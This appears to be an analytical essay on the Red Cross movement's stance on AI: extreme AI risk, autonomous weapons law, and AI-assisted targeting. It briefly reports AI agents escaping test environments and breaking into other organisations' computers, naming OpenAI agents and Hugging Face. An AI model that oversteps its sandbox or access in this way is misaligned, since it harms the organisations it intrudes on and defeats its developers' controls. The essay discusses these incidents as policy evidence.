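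Droege has good grounds for saying that ICRC staff know what weapons do to people, because they work in the hospitals and prisons of countries at war. It is harder for them to know what caused the devastation. An army with AI might destroy a city because its software recommends too many targets, or because its commanders would have accepted very high civilian losses whatever technology they had. To tell which, an observer would need to know how the army would have fought without AI, and nobody in the field can see that. Droege also chose two promises that look bad in hindsight. Promoters of guided bombs made a similar promise, and a guided bomb can at least hit one building where older bombers had to hit a district.

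States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, acting on medical forecasts of what the lasers would do to eyes. This makes the ban an odd example for an argument from experience. It is better evidence that states can prevent a harm they have not yet witnessed, which supporters of action on extreme AI risk need to show.

The ICRC's battlefield experience is no basis for estimating how likely a frontier AI catastrophe is, because none of its delegates has witnessed one. The history of broken promises is also an imperfect guide, because some of the people building frontier AI are themselves warning about it, which makers of poison gas did not usually do. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called advanced AI a possible existential risk and said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders", according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Could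 Pose 'Existential Risk To Humanity', UN Rights Chief Warns*.

The humanitarian practice of checking assurances against outcomes does carry over to AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Free Press Journal notes that Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents in tests. Humanitarian organisations need no special knowledge of machine learning to ask for records of such failures and to give them more weight than a company's description of its safeguards.

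### How far the legal mandate reaches

The ICRC has a stronger claim to be heard on AI in war, because its mandate includes working for the faithful application of IHL and preparing its development. In 2019, its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* defined its interest as two broad areas: the use of AI in warfare or other situations of violence, and its use in humanitarian action to help victims of armed conflict.

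Much of the legal work takes place in peacetime, when states negotiate treaties and train soldiers, but most of the rules of humanitarian law apply only in armed conflict. In October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution affirming that humanitarian law protects civilians against the risks of cyber activities "in situations of armed conflict". The ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* offers this resolution as the starting point for UN discussions. A criminal gang that used an AI agent to shut down a hospital in a country at peace would break criminal law but not humanitarian law.

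Civilian AI can still fall within the ICRC's remit, for example when an army licenses a general-purpose model and connects it to its targeting software. In a working paper for the same UN forum, the ICRC also lists the danger to civilians when technology companies sell products and services to warring parties. If a data centre stores hospital records and also runs an army's battle-planning software, the enemy might have legal grounds to treat the building as a military objective, and the hospital could lose its records in an attack. The ICRC wants states to agree on practical ways to protect such civilian infrastructure. A company could reduce the danger long before any war by keeping military and civilian work on separate servers.

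Of the Strategic Foresight Group's two "ultimate dangers", AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons are closer to this mandate than loss of control over AI. States have long outlawed these weapons, so the ICRC could argue that a rule against AI models that help to make them would protect an existing prohibition. No such prohibition exists for loss of control in peacetime. The ICRC could still take up the subject under the broad clause in its Statutes, but governments would have no legal reason to defer to its opinion.

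The IFRC lacks the ICRC's legal role, but in most countries its member societies would have to help the victims of an AI catastrophe, whatever its cause. This difference may help explain why the IFRC, and not the ICRC, put its name to the launch of a proposed compact on extreme AI risk.

### Harm to relief workers and the people they serve

Both organisations have reason to care about the AI that people already use against civilians and relief workers, whatever their views on catastrophic risk. In her June 2024 speech, Spoljaric said that cyber operations were disabling water and electricity and obstructing medical and humanitarian work. Staehelin said in Wuzhen that autonomous AI agents can organise complex attacks on civilian services in seconds, which leaves defenders far less time to detect and stop them. The ICRC's working paper lists attacks on medical facilities and humanitarian organisations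 among six cyber threats to people in armed conflict.

Relief organisations also hold information that an armed group would want. A list of families who receive food, with their names and locations, could help such a group find people from a particular ethnic community. In GZERO Media's *Can AI protect humanitarian aid?* (2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, explained how such data can become a liability. He pointed to an ICRC-led project to create a digital equivalent of the red cross emblem. It would mark computers and networks as protected, much as the painted emblem marks an ambulance, but attackers could still choose to ignore it.

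False information can endanger staff more directly. A convincing fake video of a Red Cross ambulance unloading rifles could get the next ambulance shot at. The IFRC devoted its *World Disasters Report 2026* to harmful information, which it treats as a humanitarian crisis in practice because it can block access to aid and erode trust. Sam Gregory directs WITNESS, an organisation that helps human rights defenders and journalists show what is real. At the panel that launched the report, he said that AI-generated material had grown within a year from a small percentage of what fact-checkers handle to potentially a majority in the current Middle East conflicts (WITNESS, *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026*, 2026). People who then asked AI tools to check the facts sometimes got inaccurate accounts of what humanitarian agencies had done.

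"Potentially a majority" is one practitioner's estimate. Fact-checkers see material that people already suspect, so the share in ordinary news feeds is probably much lower. The harm to aid work is plausible even if this estimate is wrong.

A greater difficulty is that none of these harms depends on extreme AI risk. A cheap image generator is enough to discredit a local Red Cross branch, and ordinary criminals can steal a list of names. These harms give humanitarian organisations a good reason to work on AI, but they could do that work without mentioning loss of control. The connection to extreme risk is strongest in cyber operations, because an agent that can attack one water company without help may be able to attack hundreds at once. The harm from persuasion might grow in the same way, although it is less clear when propaganda becomes a catastrophe.

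### The case for staying out

Few people have publicly argued that the Red Cross should keep out of debates on extreme AI risk, perhaps because it has hardly entered them. But a sceptic could ask why organisations with less money and more victims to help should spend anything on a disaster that may never happen. Staehelin put the number of armed conflicts at more than 130, over twice as many as fifteen years earlier. In May 2026 the Movement's leaders wrote that the demands on it had rarely been greater, and that far too many of its staff and volunteers had died in the line of duty over the past year (*Message on World Red Cross and Red Crescent Day 2026*). Donor governments have also cut their humanitarian budgets.

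The two organisations have committed few resources so far, since the launch in July took only an afternoon. But access to governments is scarcer than money. If the ICRC's president uses a half-hour meeting with a foreign minister to discuss AI, she cannot use it to discuss getting food into a besieged town. The resources required would rise quickly if either organisation tried to follow negotiations on frontier models as closely as the ICRC follows those on weapons.

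The Movement's nuclear work suggests a reply to sceptics who dismiss a danger as speculative because it has no reliable probability estimate. The conferences of 2013 and 2014 concluded that the risk of nuclear weapons being used was unacceptable even if the probability was low. In their summary of the 2020 meeting, the ICRC and the IFRC also doubted that anyone could measure this probability objectively, because estimates based on experience leave out paths to disaster that have not yet occurred. On this view, nuclear war has no reliable probability estimate either.

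This reply is sound, but it could justify work on almost any imaginable disaster. Nuclear weapons deserve attention even without that number because everyone knows how they would kill people, thousands are ready to launch, and errors have nearly set them off. The evidence on frontier AI is more mixed. AI agents have left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, so the early steps towards a loss-of-control disaster are no longer speculation. Nobody has shown that such intrusions would lead to irreversible harm on a huge scale.

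In 2019, Slim called much of the technology in AI weapons "speculative" and considered these weapons the hardest humanitarian challenge to predict. By November 2026, The News International reported that armies had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. A treaty negotiation can take about seven years, so an organisation that waits until a danger is certain may join the debate after the rules have been settled, or after armies have stopped wanting any. However, many other predicted technologies never arrived, and the warnings about them are largely forgotten.

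A sceptic could also object that relief workers are not AI experts. Slim said in the same lecture that the ICRC was "dramatically improving" its understanding of new technology. It has since gained some practical experience, including with an in-house chatbot and image recognition that helps to identify missing people. Its Global Cyber Hub in Luxembourg helped to organise a symposium in Beijing for more than 80 practitioners, researchers, policy experts and company representatives from almost 20 countries, according to the ICRC's *Humanitarian challenges today are global, and so must be the solutions*. This experience does not qualify the ICRC to judge whether a frontier model could evade its developer's controls.

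The Red Cross movement may not need to do its own technical research on AI risk. To learn how nuclear explosions would affect harvests, the ICRC and the IFRC invited scientists from institutions such as Columbia and Rutgers, published the findings and worked out the consequences for relief work. They could do the same for AI, but they would need experts who disagree with one another, because the science is less settled. A single think tank's proposal is a poor substitute for that kind of review, even if the IFRC's Secretary General speaks at its launch.

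### Climate change as a precedent

The remaining worry is that the Movement would stretch its mandate to cover everything. It faced a similar question over climate change, which is neither a war nor a single disaster. In 2021 the ICRC and the IFRC launched a Climate and Environment Charter and invited the whole humanitarian sector to sign. In the joint release *ICRC-IFRC: Humanitarian agencies combine against existential threat of climate change*, Chapagain, who would open the AI event five years later, called climate change "an existential threat to humanity".

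Despite that phrase, the charter mostly covers familiar work. Most of its seven commitments concern what humanitarian organisations do themselves, such as helping the people most at risk to adapt, supporting local leaders and cutting their own emissions. One commits signatories to use their influence for "more ambitious climate action", without favouring any particular government's policies. An organisation could sign the charter and still spend nearly all its time on relief.

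The two organisations could also point to victims. The IFRC calculated that disasters related to climate and weather affected 97.6 million people in 2019. Slim had described millions in countries such as Mali, Somalia and Afghanistan who suffered from conflict and climate shocks at once. ICRC staff were already helping these people, so the organisation came to climate policy through its own field work. Loss of control over AI has no comparable group of victims, but cyber attacks and false information do. A humanitarian policy on AI could begin with those harms, as the charter began with floods and heatwaves.

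The climate precedent therefore supports a wider remit, provided the organisations build it from harms they already deal with. It also suggests what a serious commitment involves. The ICRC and the IFRC wrote the climate charter together, consulted the rest of the sector, gained 25 signatories within about a month and set themselves concrete targets. The ICRC has had an AI policy since 2024, but it covers the organisation's own use of the technology.

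## What limits does the ICRC want on autonomous weapons, and do its arguments hold?

The ICRC has made only general remarks on frontier AI, but its demands on autonomous weapons are detailed, in places down to the wording of a treaty clause. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all the others. It has called for binding rules since 2021. It made its legal case at length in the December 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, followed by a short advocacy paper in June 2026 and a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts in August.

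### From activation to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Some models wait for an operator to approve the strike, and others can strike without it. To let one strike without approval, the crew sets an area, a flying time and a "target profile" (a general description such as the radar signal, shape or speed of a type of military vehicle), then activates the munition. Its sensors measure what is below, its software compares the measurements with the profile, and a close enough match triggers the strike.

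The crew has chosen a target description and an area, but no particular vehicle. The ICRC explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. If a troop carrier drives into the area after five minutes, the munition hits it immediately, but if a farmer's lorry with a similar outline comes first, the munition may hit that instead. The crew might not know which vehicle was hit until afterwards.

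If a pilot picks out one troop carrier and fires a self-steering missile at it, the ICRC does not count the missile as an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target.

### What AI adds

An autonomous weapon does not need AI. The ICRC treats a mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, and warships have long carried missile defences that run on simple rules. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told AFP that people usually associate the subject with drones, but that missiles and bombs can be autonomous too (Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026)). Not every drone is autonomous. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) gives the example of a remotely controlled drone whose operator makes all the decisions about targets and force. Software that only advises a commander also falls outside the definition.

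AI can add a further kind of uncertainty. Soldiers who lay a mine know how it works but not who will step on it, while soldiers who launch a weapon that uses machine learning may not know what it will respond to either. An engineer can read and check a hand-written target profile, such as a radar frequency and a range of speeds. A model that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures contains no such readable description, and the weapon may fire at something else for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The ICRC is also concerned about software that keeps learning after activation, because by the time the weapon strikes, its software differs somewhat from the version reviewers approved. In a swarm, many weapons react to one another, and their commander may know only the probability of each outcome.

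In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* claimed that AI increases unpredictability "exponentially", particularly if it is non-deterministic. The paper gives no measurements to support "exponentially". Determinism is also a poor test of predictability, since a program that always gives the same answer for the same picture can still be badly wrong about a different one. AI also sometimes makes a weapon's effects easier to predict. If a weapon's software reliably tells tanks from tractors, its user is less uncertain about what it will hit than the user of an anti-vehicle mine, which explodes under either.

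The ICRC's argument about enemy behaviour is better. Opponents in war use decoys, false signals and hacking to make a weapon fail, so good results on a test range are weaker evidence of reliability than they would be for a civilian machine. According to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Gisel also made the argument about AI exceeding its designers' limits, and asked people to imagine such software in a weapon. The ICRC repeated that argument after the review conference.

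### What states would ban and what they would restrict

The ICRC supports a two-tier approach, in which states prohibit autonomous weapons that pose unacceptable risks and regulate the rest. The June paper states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its user cannot understand, predict and explain how it functions and what effects it will have. The unpredictability may come from the weapon's design or from the circumstances of its use, so a weapon that is predictable on the open sea might be unlawful in a city. The user needs only reasonable certainty.

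The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cover any designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a clause under which states could not in any circumstances develop or use weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition in the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

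For every other autonomous weapon, the December 2025 paper asks for a combination of limits:

- on targets, to objects that are military objectives by nature
- on the area and the length of time in which the weapon operates
- on scale, including the number of strikes it can carry out
- on situations, to those where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on unsupervised use, so that as far as feasible a person can monitor the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off

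If supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

"By nature" is a technical term. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature because they contribute to military action for as long as they work. A hotel can become one "by use" while troops sleep in it, and a bridge can become one "by purpose" when enemy forces are about to cross it, but either can lose that status within hours. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon with no change in its outline.

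A hypothetical example shows how the limits work together. Suppose 200 civilian lorries an hour enter a weapon's area, and its sensors mistake one in a thousand for a military vehicle. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.2 an hour, or about 0.03 in ten minutes and 4.8 in a day. If the army keeps civilian traffic out, the number falls to zero, however bad the sensors are. A cap of two strikes limits the damage if the error rate is much higher in battle than in tests.

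The draft before government experts in August 2026 prohibited the use of weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. It did not ban targeting people, and its drafters had removed an earlier rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the limit, but still called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It would evidently rather start negotiations on an incomplete text than wait for a complete one. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the review conference, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

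### Why the law needs a person's judgement

The ICRC's legal argument starts from the fact that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions address human beings. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but commanders and soldiers must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. They must make it before activating an autonomous weapon, because nobody makes a further decision before the strike. The ICRC concludes that they must satisfy themselves that every possible strike would be lawful, whichever person or object triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must allow for every relevant change they could reasonably foresee.

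This conclusion depends partly on when an attack begins, which the ICRC acknowledges lawyers dispute. The ICRC says an attack begins when the weapon is activated. The alternative view is that it begins when the sensors find a match, but then the legal assessment would fall at a moment when no person is making one. If people must make the assessment, that is a good reason to prefer the ICRC's reading.

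But the facts can change between activation and strike, and sensors can't detect some of them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell them for profit, but loses it during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. The two thefts could look the same to a camera.

Proportionality raises the same problem. The number of civilians near a target depends on the place and the hour, neither of which the commander knows exactly. The military advantage varies too, since destroying a radar just before an air raid is worth much more than destroying it afterwards. Precautions are also harder to take, because a commander cannot easily warn residents of a strike whose location is still undetermined. The ICRC does not accept the choice of weapon as an excuse for failing to warn them. If it is feasible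 to use another weapon that would allow a warning or a last-minute cancellation, the law may require the commander to use it.

This argument is strong, but its strength depends on how long the weapon is active and how much can change around it. Commanders have always acted on information that was slightly out of date by the time a shell landed, but information is much more likely to become seriously outdated during an hour over a busy road than during ten seconds over an empty sea. The argument therefore strongly supports limits on time, area and surroundings. It supports a complete ban on targeting people only if there are practically no circumstances in which a person's status is stable enough. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations, which leaves open the possibility that some exist.

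### A person reduced to sensor data

The ethical argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Gisel told AFP that these weapons reduce human beings to data, which sensors capture and algorithms analyse, and that this machine process finally decides who lives and who dies. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of the ICRC's work, lists the loss of human agency, the loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility as concerns. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* raises the related concern that autonomous weapons put more time, space and mental separation between a decision to use force and its consequences.

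The ICRC does not always describe the machine's role in the same way. Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, warned of a world in which "machines can choose who lives and who dies". The December 2025 paper, which does not cover ethics in full, states that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both accounts can be accurate. An officer decides that people who match a description will die, and the weapon's sensors determine which people those are. The moral objection is that nobody decides to kill the particular person who dies. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker, makes the same objection in *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post on the ICRC's blog, when he writes that nobody "holds that death in conscience" at the moment it happens.

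But a gunner who shells a trench doesn't decide to kill any particular person either, and often sees only coordinates. There is still a real difference of degree, because the gunner's side has at least judged that enemy fighters are in the trench now, and the user of an autonomous weapon may not know that much.

Armoured vehicles are a harder case. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank, within limits, although the attack would probably kill the soldiers inside. They would die because of sensor data about the tank, without anyone having considered them individually. If it is wrong to let a machine process determine who dies, it is not obvious why being inside a tank should make a difference. The legal argument explains the distinction better, because a soldier on foot can become a protected person in seconds, while a tank remains a military objective from one minute to the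 next.

### A radar on a shared building

One of Gisel's examples was a loitering munition that searches for an enemy radar and finds one on infrastructure that civilians also use. Suppose the radar is on the roof of a port's control tower. The munition does not target people, and it is predictable if tests show that it responds only to that type of signal. The radar is a military objective by nature if the army built it for air defence. If it is the port's own radar and the army only receives its data, it is a military objective by use at most, and the limit on targets would rule out the strike.

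Even the army's own radar could not be attacked, because there are civilians in the tower. The commander could not release the munition over the port at all. The same munition could search for and strike the same kind of radar over empty desert, within limits on time, area and number of strikes, and with an operator ready to call it off.

This is stricter than current law, which allows an attack on the tower if the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The ICRC accepts that when the strikes belong to a single attack on an air-defence system, a commander may weigh each one in light of the whole attack. Under its proposed rule, the commander could do this only for weapons that a person aims, not for autonomous weapons.

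The change has military disadvantages. Radar crews switch off their sets to avoid attack, and a munition that can wait for the signal to return is useful because it counters this tactic. An enemy might also exploit the rule by moving radars onto civilian roofs, although the law already requires armies to avoid this where feasible. But someone would have to look at the tower and the people around it shortly before the strike, which seems to justify these disadvantages when the building is full of civilians.

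### A soldier who surrenders

Suppose an army gives a munition a profile of armed people in enemy uniform and sends it over a trench for thirty minutes. After twenty minutes, a soldier in the trench puts down his rifle and raises his hands. He is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and nobody may attack him. The ICRC points out that his movements might look to a sensor like those of a soldier preparing to shoulder a weapon and fire. A white flag might not help, since some states understand it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A wounded man who lies still or waves incoherently would be in the same danger.

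The crew couldn't have known at activation that this man would surrender, but they knew that somebody might. Under existing law, their lawyers could argue at length about whether that made the attack unlawful. The ICRC's proposed ban would avoid that argument by prohibiting the army from developing the munition. The ICRC adds that armies that used such weapons in swarms might break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

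A soldier can also surrender while an artillery shell is in the air, and the law does not blame the gunner. A munition active for only ten seconds over a trench from which people were shooting would leave hardly more time for surrender than the shell's flight does. The ICRC's answer to such cases is practical. In its published answers to common questions, it says that armies could in theory use anti-personnel mines lawfully but overwhelmingly do not, and that an outright prohibition is clearer for soldiers than a set of conditions. The comparison helps its case but is imperfect, because a mine can lie in the ground for decades and a loitering munition runs out of power.

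### Would machines fight more humanely?

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that machines could spare people whom soldiers would kill. They argue that machines should be compared with soldiers as they actually behave, and that many soldiers behave badly, shooting too early out of fear or taking revenge out of anger. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known advocate of this view, has argued that a robot can hold its fire until it is sure because it does not need to protect itself.

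The ICRC replies, as Droege told the Security Council, that high-tech conflicts have been no less harmful to civilians. That record is little evidence of how an autonomous weapon would compare with an infantryman in the same street. In its March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC explained that it judges weapons by their actual effects or, if nobody has deployed them yet, by their foreseeable ones. Autonomous weapons that target people have hardly any recorded effects, so both sides rely mostly on forecasts.

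There are better replies to the claim that autonomous weapons would be more precise and less emotional than soldiers. A precise weapon hits whatever its sensors selected, even if they selected the wrong man. A panicking soldier may kill one family, but a software fault could recur in every munition that runs the software. A machine without anger also has no reluctance. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas a machine will carry out a massacre if its owners write the target profile for one. Gisel predicted that terrorist groups, criminal organisations and repressive governments would certainly use anti-personnel autonomous weapons if anyone developed them.

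Armies could also get much of the humane benefit while leaving the decision to attack to a human. Software that spots raised hands could block a strike that an operator had ordered, and the operator would still have to approve every strike. Armies would lose speed and the ability to attack when the enemy jams the radio link, which are serious military advantages but not humanitarian ones.

Nobody has yet shown that a machine can recognise surrender, injury or civilian status in battle better than soldiers do, and those who want to deploy one should have to prove that it can. If they did, the ICRC's legal case against autonomous weapons that target people would be much weaker, and its proposed ban would rest mainly on the ethical argument.

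### Is existing law enough?

Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that at the review conference in November 2026, some states said existing humanitarian law was sufficient, while more than 100 asked for new law. The first group's view has some support, because the ICRC says that the law already imposes strict constraints and that its own recommendations are grounded in existing rules. If so, states could apply those rules, and their legal reviews should stop an unlawful weapon before armies buy it.

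The ICRC has given two reasons for wanting a treaty anyway. Peter Maurer, then its president, said in a statement that new rules should clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and supplement that law, including on fundamental ethical concerns. Clarity matters because governments disagree about what the general rules require of an autonomous weapon, so two honest legal reviewers could examine the same munition and reach opposite conclusions. Autonomous weapons are also harder to review, because nobody can properly review a system whose behaviour is opaque.

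The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons mostly restates the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people goes further, and so does its requirement that no civilians be present. The ICRC acknowledged in August 2026 that some of its proposals would go beyond existing law. States that accepted those proposals would give up some attacks that are lawful today, and the ICRC's case is easier to assess when it says so plainly.

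The ICRC has the stronger argument on whether existing law needs clarification. Conference president Julien Thoni said afterwards that the next two years of work would establish which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). States would not need two years to establish this if existing law already gave an agreed answer.

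### Defences that must act in seconds

A missile first seen 20 kilometres from a ship and flying at 700 metres per second will arrive in about 29 seconds. If several come at once, no crew can consider each one separately, so the ship could be sunk if a rule required human approval for every shot.

The ICRC does not propose such a rule. Gisel described how sailors supervise their ship's missile defences without approving each strike, and he considered the risk to civilians limited when these defences are used on the high seas against missiles with a recognisable signature. They fire at objects that are military by nature, usually far from civilians, and a person can switch them off. On this point, the ICRC's critics mostly object to a total ban, which it has never proposed.

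The ICRC's proposal is less convincing on land. Many armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which destroy an incoming rocket just before it hits. The ICRC counts these among the autonomous weapons already in use. If states confined all such weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, a tank crew in a town would apparently have to turn its protection off, and a city could not use an autonomous gun to shoot down rockets aimed at its residents. Fragments from an interception can hurt people, but the rocket may well hurt more of them. A treaty would need an exception for weapons that fire only at incoming projectiles, or a careful definition of when civilians are "present".

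The argument from speed is much weaker for offensive weapons. An attacking army usually decides when to strike, so it can often choose a weapon that leaves time for human judgement.

### Defining and checking a ban on targeting people

Suppose a munition homes in on the signal of a military backpack radio. Its target profile describes an object, but it will predictably hit the soldier carrying the radio. Similarly, a weapon that targets motorcycles will kill their riders. The ICRC's clause deals with some of this by covering profiles that "otherwise" represent people, and by covering how an army uses a weapon as well as how engineers designed it. The ban would probably cover the radio-seeking munition but might not cover the motorcycle-seeking weapon, and negotiators would have to specify whether it does. Most legal definitions have borderline cases like these, and they are not a good reason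 to abandon the rule.

*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British disarmament group Article 36, supports a ban on targeting people but stresses that it would not be sufficient alone. A weapon aimed only at vehicles can still kill a family in a car, so the ICRC's restrictions matter as much as its prohibitions.

Verification is the weakest part of the proposal. The same drone could wait for an operator's approval one day and strike without it the next, after a software change that no inspector could see from outside. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks. In Libya in 2020, a loitering munition reportedly attacked retreating fighters without human authorisation for the specific strike, but wreckage alone can't show whether an operator authorised it.

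The ICRC's working paper contains no inspection scheme. It does defend a requirement in the draft that the operation of these weapons be traceable. This could give investigators a record of each strike, but the army under suspicion would normally hold that record. The ICRC also says that autonomous weapons are cheap to build and have few technical barriers. That makes early rules more urgent and secret violations easier.

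A ban could do some good even without inspectors. Law-abiding armies would know what not to order, companies would know what not to build, and selling such weapons openly would be a breach. The prohibition on attacking civilians has no inspection system either, and few people think armies would behave better without it. But a government that feared its enemy was cheating would have little means of finding out, and might keep the option of using such weapons for that reason.

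## What does it say about AI in targeting, cyber operations and nuclear command?

A ban on weapons that select their own targets would not cover most military AI. For example, it would not apply to software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, an AI tool that breaks into a power company's network, or a computer that warns a president of incoming missiles. The ICRC addressed all three uses in April 2025, after the UN Secretary-General asked for views on military AI. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains 16 recommendations on software that advises commanders, a one-sentence rule that such software must never enter nuclear command, and a request that states examine the law on cyber operations.

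### From a phone signal to an air strike

An AI decision-support system gathers and analyses data, then gives a commander information or recommendations. Typical inputs are satellite images, drone footage, social media posts and mobile phone signals. Suppose an army is looking for members of an enemy unit. The software tracks phones that the army has linked to the unit and proposes as targets the buildings where the phones stay overnight. An analyst checks each proposal against other intelligence. A planner chooses a weapon and estimates how many civilians it would harm, and a commander, often with a lawyer's advice, approves or rejects the attack.

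An error can enter at any step. If a fighter has given his phone to his brother, the software may track the brother accurately, and drone footage will seem to confirm that the fighter sleeps in that house. The planner will then count the brother as a combatant in the estimate. The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. This can also happen without AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old site.

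War can also quickly make a model's training data out of date, because armies change their tactics once fighting starts. A model that learned in peacetime to associate lorries moving at night with the army may mistake families fleeing after dark for troops.

Armies accept these problems mainly because they want to decide faster than the enemy. Staehelin (2025), in *The Shaping of International Rules on AI and AI Governance*, describes this as a change "from human speed to machine speed". Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that one army's speed pushes its adversaries to develop similar systems. Commanders who would prefer to take more time over a decision may then feel unable to do so.

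### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is particularly strong under pressure. The ICRC fears that an officer who launches an attack based only on the software's output will serve as a "human rubber stamp". The following invented figures illustrate how much the volume of proposals matters.

Suppose the software proposes ten targets a day, one in ten is wrong, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors. On average, one proposal a day is wrong and reviewers approve 0.2 wrong targets a day, or one every five days. Now suppose the software proposes a hundred a day with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only 30% of the errors. Ten proposals a day are wrong, and reviewers approve seven of them. In general,

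wrong approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of proposals, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Wrong approvals have risen 35-fold. Volume accounts for a factor of 10 (100 ÷ 10), and weaker review accounts for a factor of 3.5 (0.7 ÷ 0.2). The software is exactly as accurate as before.

The two factors are connected because more proposals leave less time for each. One reviewer working an eight-hour day can spend 48 minutes on each of ten proposals but less than five minutes on each of a hundred. With ten times as many reviewers, an army could keep the catch rate at 80% and bring wrong approvals down to two a day. Better software could also help, but its error rate would have to fall from one in ten to one in 350 to get back to 0.2 wrong approvals a day with hurried review.

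The faster system also finds many more genuine targets, but a larger share of its approved targets are wrong. If reviewers approve every correct proposal, about 2% of approved targets are wrong in the slow case and about 7% in the fast one.

### What is known about real strikes

The best-known allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew about a tenth of its identifications were wrong. They said reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each identification, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database that analysts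 use to cross-check intelligence.

The officers' account closely resembles the hurried case in the example. In both accounts, analysts used software while identifying targets, but the accounts differ on whether it recommended people to attack. Nobody outside the army has been able to compare the system's output with the strikes, so the number of people who died because of its errors is unknown. The officers also said that commanders had accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one low-ranking militant. If so, this limit, which people had set, would have led to many civilian deaths even if every identification had been correct.

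The evidence that the United States has used AI in targeting is firmer, but there is even less evidence of the effects. In February 2024 an official of US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people had checked the results. The official's account does not establish whether the strikes killed more or fewer civilians than they would have without AI.

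### What the ICRC asks armies to do

The 16 recommendations came out of two years of meetings. According to the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law and human rights, brought together lawyers, soldiers and engineers. The meetings led to a 2024 joint report on the experts' discussions, and Arthur Holland Michel wrote a separate study the same year. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024) then proposed limits on how these systems are designed and used, to keep legal judgements with people. The ICRC calls its recommendations preliminary, and they are not binding.

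Some of the ICRC's recommendations would lower the software's error rate. The ICRC wants developers to use data that represent the place where the army will fight, including where civilians live and how they move. Tests should include the tricks an enemy is likely to try. Developers should test the software again if the army puts it to a new use or if it performs worse than expected in combat. Armies should use it only for tasks on which they have rigorously tested it.

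Other measures would help reviewers catch errors. The screen should show which data led to a recommendation and how recent they are, without overwhelming the user, and should let the user challenge the result. Training should teach users to recognise automation bias. Users must also compare the output with all other reasonably available information and must not make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. In the borrowed-phone case, the analyst would need evidence independent of the phone, such as a recent photograph of the man in the house.

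To counter speed, the ICRC recommends "tactical patience", the old military practice of waiting and watching before acting. Armies might deliberately slow down at certain points to leave time for thought. This is probably the most useful recommendation, since careful review depends on time, but it is weakly worded. The ICRC says only that armies "should consider" how to preserve the practice, and proposes no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many targets one officer may approve in a day. Without some measure of this kind, an outsider would find it hard to tell a real review from a formality, though no single number would suit both a tank in a desert and a man in an apartment block.

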